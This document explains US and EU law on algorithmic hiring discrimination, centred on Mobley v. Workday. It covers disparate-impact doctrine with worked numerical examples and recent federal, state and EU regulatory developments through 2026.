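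The second version of the complaint described more than 100 unsuccessful applications since 2017, all to companies that used Workday. One was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements matched the contract work Mobley was already doing there. Mobley submitted another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m., which suggests that a program made the decision. The résumé listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, so software could have inferred Mobley's race, sex and approximate age. Mobley also alleged that some employers used personality tests that people with depression or anxiety were likely to do badly on, and that Workday's screening drew on pymetrics.

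A long run of rejections is weak evidence of discrimination by itself. If applicants have a 3% chance of an interview for each job, and the outcomes are independent, about 5% of those who apply for 100 jobs will get no interviews. If the chance is 1%, about 37% will get none. Many people would have a record like Mobley's even if the software treated everyone fairly. A stronger case would compare how often the software advanced similar applicants of different races and ages, which requires records that applicants don't have. Mobley did not need those records at the motion-to-dismiss stage, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a complaint has to assume that its factual claims are true.

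### Why a vendor can count as an employer

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Workday's argument that federal discrimination law did not cover a software vendor. Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination all define an employer to include its agents. Lin ruled that a company can be an agent if an employer hands over part of its traditional role to it, such as rejecting candidates or choosing whom to interview. This applies whether the agent uses people or a program to do the work.

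At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that secretly designed its tool to reject everyone from historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so they would not be guilty of intentional discrimination. If the law did not cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable. Treating the vendor as an agent allows it to be held liable, but doesn't make every supplier responsible. If a manager sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and discards the older ones, the company that made the spreadsheet software has played no part in the choice.

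Lin rejected the argument that Workday was also an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that Workday finds workers for employers. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects does not amount to intending them. Mobley can ask to restore those claims if evidence of intent emerges.

The remaining claims concern disparate impact, which doesn't require intent. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes a statement in which Workday said that its technology considers only job qualifications, not protected traits. That defense addresses disparate treatment but not disparate impact. Workday also said that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups, which is more relevant, but the statement included no results.

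### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025, Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim as a collective action, a group lawsuit whose members have to sign up. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) explains that the standard at this stage was low. Mobley only had to make a plausible case that the applicants had faced a common policy, namely the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen them. Workday objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the alleged scale of the discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

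The collective covers several tools. According to the court's order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and gives employers a rating such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". In July 2025, Lin added applicants processed using the AI features of HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. Workday argued that HiredScore used different algorithms, but Lin left that question for the court's next review of the collective.

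In March 2026, Lin ruled that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the age law. HR Dive (2026) notes that two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country had reached the opposite conclusion. Lin later refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If a higher court agrees with Workday, the federal age claims could fail regardless of the evidence about the software.

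By then the case had three more named plaintiffs and new claims, including sex discrimination. Workday argued that California's discrimination law could not protect people who lived in other states and applied for jobs there. Lin rejected this on June 22, 2026, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed and ran its screening tools from its California headquarters. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that an agent is directly liable for its own conduct under the state law. Workday's liability therefore does not depend on its customers' liability.

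The same ruling let Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, continue a disability claim based on proxies. She alleges that hiring software can infer poor health from medical leave or gaps in employment. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* points out that Workday had disputed only whether she was allowed to add this theory, so the ruling is little evidence of its strength. Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

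### Workday's motion to break up the collective

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. The plaintiffs also want the court to approve nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, as Dayton's BIN 1340 and other outlets have reported (*Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to reject the proposed classes and break up the age collective.

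According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two companies built the three challenged features, that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored or screened the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It argues that rejection by an employer that uses Workday does not show that the AI scored or screened the applicant, because many customers never turned on the features.

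Combining figures from so many employers could hide disparities that run in opposite directions at different employers, as in a pooled audit, but examining each employer separately may leave the plaintiffs with too few applicants to prove a disparity. A group lawsuit makes the most sense if the tools share a component that affects older applicants the same way everywhere, which is what the plaintiffs allege.

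Workday also notes that the plaintiffs' written statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This suggests that many of the rejections had other causes, but it can't show that the features made no difference, because people join such a lawsuit after employers have turned them down. If employers with a feature rejected 90% of older applicants and those without it rejected 80%, a group made up only of rejected applicants would still report rejection by both kinds of employer, and their statements would not reveal the 10-point difference.

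More damagingly, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data Workday had handed over did not include applicants' ages. The expert also declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. Nobody can calculate selection rates for older and younger applicants without their ages or some substitute. Graduation dates might provide a rough one.

Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but few are likely to take a large company to court over a job they might not have got anyway. Neither side has yet proved whether Workday's tools caused any disparity.

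### How a disparate-impact claim works

The Supreme Court established disparate-impact liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both excluded Black applicants and employees more often than white ones. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

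The hiring example from the start illustrates each of the three steps. The system selected 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 32 of 100 from group B.

At the first step, the worker has to prove that a particular practice caused the disparity. A gap of 18 points between groups of this size would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, so the numbers are probably enough. But the worker also has to show that the software caused the gap. If the employer rejected people without a degree before their applications reached the software, the degree requirement might be the cause. Title VII lets a worker challenge several parts of a selection process together if nobody can separate their effects, which could matter for a model that combines hundreds of facts.

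At the second step, the employer has to justify the practice by the needs of the job. Here, 56 of the 82 people selected (68%) were suited to the job, compared with 14 of the 118 rejected (12%). An employer with these results would have a strong defense, even though the system's impact ratio is only 0.64.

At the third step, the worker must identify a less harmful alternative that is equally effective. A method with equal selection rates would not count if it chose noticeably worse workers. Title VII therefore lets an employer keep a tool that selects groups at very different rates, as long as the tool serves a real purpose and there is no equally good substitute.

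The age law is more lenient toward employers. An employer can defend a practice by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, whether or not a less harmful method existed. The plaintiffs could therefore lose even if they prove that Workday's tools reject older applicants more often.

### Equally accurate models with different disparities

Software makes the third step more important, because developers can usually build many models that predict about equally well. One model might rely heavily on typing speed and another on a sample of real work. The two could make the same number of mistakes but about different people, as in this table for the 200 applicants.

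| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Suited people selected from A | 40 | 38 |
| Unsuited people selected from A | 10 | 7 |
| Suited people selected from B | 16 | 18 |
| Unsuited people selected from B | 16 | 19 |
| All people selected | 82 | 82 |
| Suited people selected | 56 | 56 |
| Impact ratio | 0.64 | 0.82 |

With either model, the employer selects 82 people, of whom 56 are suited to the job. Only the second model passes the four-fifths rule. If the work sample costs no more than the typing test, an employer would have trouble explaining why it insisted on the first model.

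It is hard to find such a model and show that it will work on future applicants. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas studied this problem in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025). One obstacle is that an alternative is nearly always available in hindsight. Someone who knew how all 200 applicants would turn out could take the first model's decisions, reject five of the unsuited people selected from A and select five more unsuited people from B. The number of mistakes would stay the same and the gap would shrink by 10 points. But these changes rely on knowing how those particular applicants turn out, so they would not help with the next 200. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory algorithm is not enough, and that courts would also have to judge what is reasonable.

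With only 100 applicants per group, the second model's advantage might also be due to luck and disappear among new applicants. A developer would have to confirm it on separate data, as the Seldonian method does.

The search can also be enormous. If a developer can include or leave out each of 40 facts about an applicant, there are more than a trillion combinations, even before the developer decides how much weight to give each fact. Laufer and colleagues proved that finding a less discriminatory model is, in general, NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. This result concerns the worst case, and they argue that it is not a severe limit in practice. Pymetrics, for example, routinely searched for models that passed the four-fifths rule. A developer can rarely prove that no better model exists, but the legal test concerns only a better alternative, not the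 best one.

Workers would struggle to look for that alternative because they have neither the model nor the training data. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that companies should therefore have a duty to search for one before using a model. Such a duty would make the third step more effective, but it would also require employers or vendors to examine results by race and sex, which some lawyers consider dangerous in itself.

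### What Ricci v. DeStefano forbids

An employer trying to avoid disparate impact can violate Title VII's ban on disparate treatment. The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, gave an exam to decide which firefighters to promote. White candidates did better than others, and the city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment. An employer may take such a step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and New Haven lacked that evidence.

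An employer therefore can't throw out a tool's results just because the impact ratio is unfavorable. It also needs good evidence that the tool isn't job-related or that an equally good alternative exists. Choosing the second model in the table before anyone applies is safer, because no applicant has a result to lose yet. If the employer ranks the 200 applicants with one model, looks at the racial breakdown and then switches to the other, it is in much the same position as New Haven. The 1991 ban on adjusting scores also prevents it from keeping the first model and lowering group B's cut-off.

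### The Justice Department's opinion

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. It argued that almost any job requirement affects some group more than another, so penalizing employers for those differences pushes them to make decisions by race. The government cannot discriminate by race, and in the Office's view it also cannot pressure employers to do so.

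The Office did not conclude that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions must disappear. It proposed to treat a disparity as a clue that may expose hidden intentional discrimination, and it reinterpreted each of the three steps to fit:

- The worker must show, from the first complaint onward, that the particular practice caused the disparity and not some outside factor.
- The employer need only show that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Tests and background checks count as job-related unless they have no plausible connection to the work.
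- The worker must prove that an alternative would work just as well, including its cost. If that is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

Under this reading, the employer in the example would not need figures showing that 68% of the people it selected were suited to the job. It could probably rely on the plausible idea that applicants whose résumés better match the job advertisement make better employees. The Justice Department said that businesses could use aptitude tests and SAT scores without fear that different results between groups would be enough to break the law.

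The opinion states that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, so an employer that picked the second model because of its impact ratio might be accused of discriminating against group A. Yet the opinion also treats refusing to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact as a sign of discrimination. An employer could try to avoid this conflict by choosing the second model for another reason, such as a preference for work samples, but many employers will discover the alternative only by comparing results by race.

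### The reply from former officials

Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarizes a rebuttal published on July 1 by former EEOC leaders, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang. They argue that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination, because since 1964 it has also forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They object that the Justice Department relied heavily on Justice Scalia's solo opinion in *Ricci* and ignored how the majority had reconciled the two halves of the law. They also say the department offered no evidence that the doctrine pressures employers to decide by race.

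The rebuttal is persuasive about the second step. In 1991 Congress required employers to demonstrate that a practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Presuming that tests are job-related shifts much of that burden to the worker. The Justice Department's concern about quotas has better support. The Supreme Court has expressed the same concern, though it responded by limiting disparate-impact claims rather than abolishing them.

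The former officials call disparate-impact law "one of the few legal guardrails" for automated hiring. They fear employers will take the opinion as permission to use AI tools that nobody has checked against the requirements of the job. A vendor's model may find patterns that no manager would think to look for, such as the verbs in Amazon's data, and a plausible explanation of how those patterns relate to the job would not show whether they predict good work.

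### What the opinion leaves in place

The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that advises employers. Applicants can still sue, as Mobley did, and so can states under their own laws. The opinion also does not cover the age discrimination law, because the Constitution does not treat age as it treats race. It would therefore not directly affect the collective action against Workday.

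In April 2025, however, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights cases, and the EEOC dropped the disparate impact cases it was pursuing. The agency had supported Mobley's argument earlier in the lawsuit, citing guidance on hiring algorithms that it later deleted. Applicants who suspect a hiring tool of discrimination now have to rely mainly on state agencies and private lawyers, who seldom take cases when nobody can get the data.

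The four-fifths rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. The Office of Legal Counsel called the guidelines unlawful but said they were still in effect. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) notes that this gives the EEOC an opening to withdraw or rewrite them, and a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House. If the rule disappears, employers would lose a familiar benchmark, but workers could still use impact ratios and tests of statistical significance as evidence because Title VII does not specify a number.

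Economists quoted in the same article advise companies to keep measuring disparities because they will need the data if someone sues. Some employers have become less interested in measuring them, partly to save money. Fewer audits would make it harder to tell whether a tool discriminates.

### State laws

Illinois comes closest to requiring a nondiscriminatory outcome. Mills reports that since January 2026, the state's human rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions in ways that have a discriminatory effect. An employer can be liable even if it tried hard to avoid that effect. But the law does not make the tool fair, and an employer may learn that it has broken the law only after the tool has rejected people.

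Colorado's original AI Act would have required employers to use "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems. A company could have met that standard with a tool that turned out to discriminate, or breached it with one that happened to be fair. The requirement was due to take effect at the end of June 2026, but on May 14 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Mills also calls the replacement a reasonable-care law, but it appears to rely mostly on disclosure. From January 2027, companies would have to tell people when an automated tool influences an important decision about them, explain an unfavorable result and offer a human review.

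Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from defending against a discrimination claim by saying that they used an automated tool. An employer's own bias tests may count in its favor, but Mills notes that passing them does not protect it from liability. From October 2027, employers must also give notices that include the tool's purpose and the kinds of data it uses.

Under Lin's decision on agents, Workday can't defend itself in California by saying that its customers made the decisions. Connecticut's rule about excuses likewise prevents an employer from defending itself by blaming the software. Neither rule determines whether a given disparity is unlawful.

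### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. It also classifies several police tools as high-risk, including some that assess a person's risk of offending (predicting crime from a profile alone is banned) and systems that identify people remotely by their faces. Software that maps where burglaries are likely does not clearly fall under any of the listed uses.

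The duties for these systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027. Developers will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take suitable steps to prevent them. They must also document the system, state its accuracy and reduce its risks to an acceptable level. The Act does not set a maximum difference between groups in selection or error rates, so two developers could meet the same duty with very different gaps.

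Employers will have to monitor how the system works, tell candidates that they are using it and assign trained people to oversee it. Police forces and other public bodies must assess a system's likely effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. This resembles the British equality duty at issue in the Bridges case. Two qualified people must generally also confirm a facial match separately before anyone acts on it, although legislators can exempt the police where they consider this disproportionate.

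Most of these duties require care, and some require disclosure. They apply before a system causes harm, whereas American lawsuits generally come afterward, and they should produce some of the records that Mobley's lawyers lack. European equality law also applies, and it requires a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group to be an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. An employer could therefore meet every requirement of the AI Act and still lose a discrimination case.
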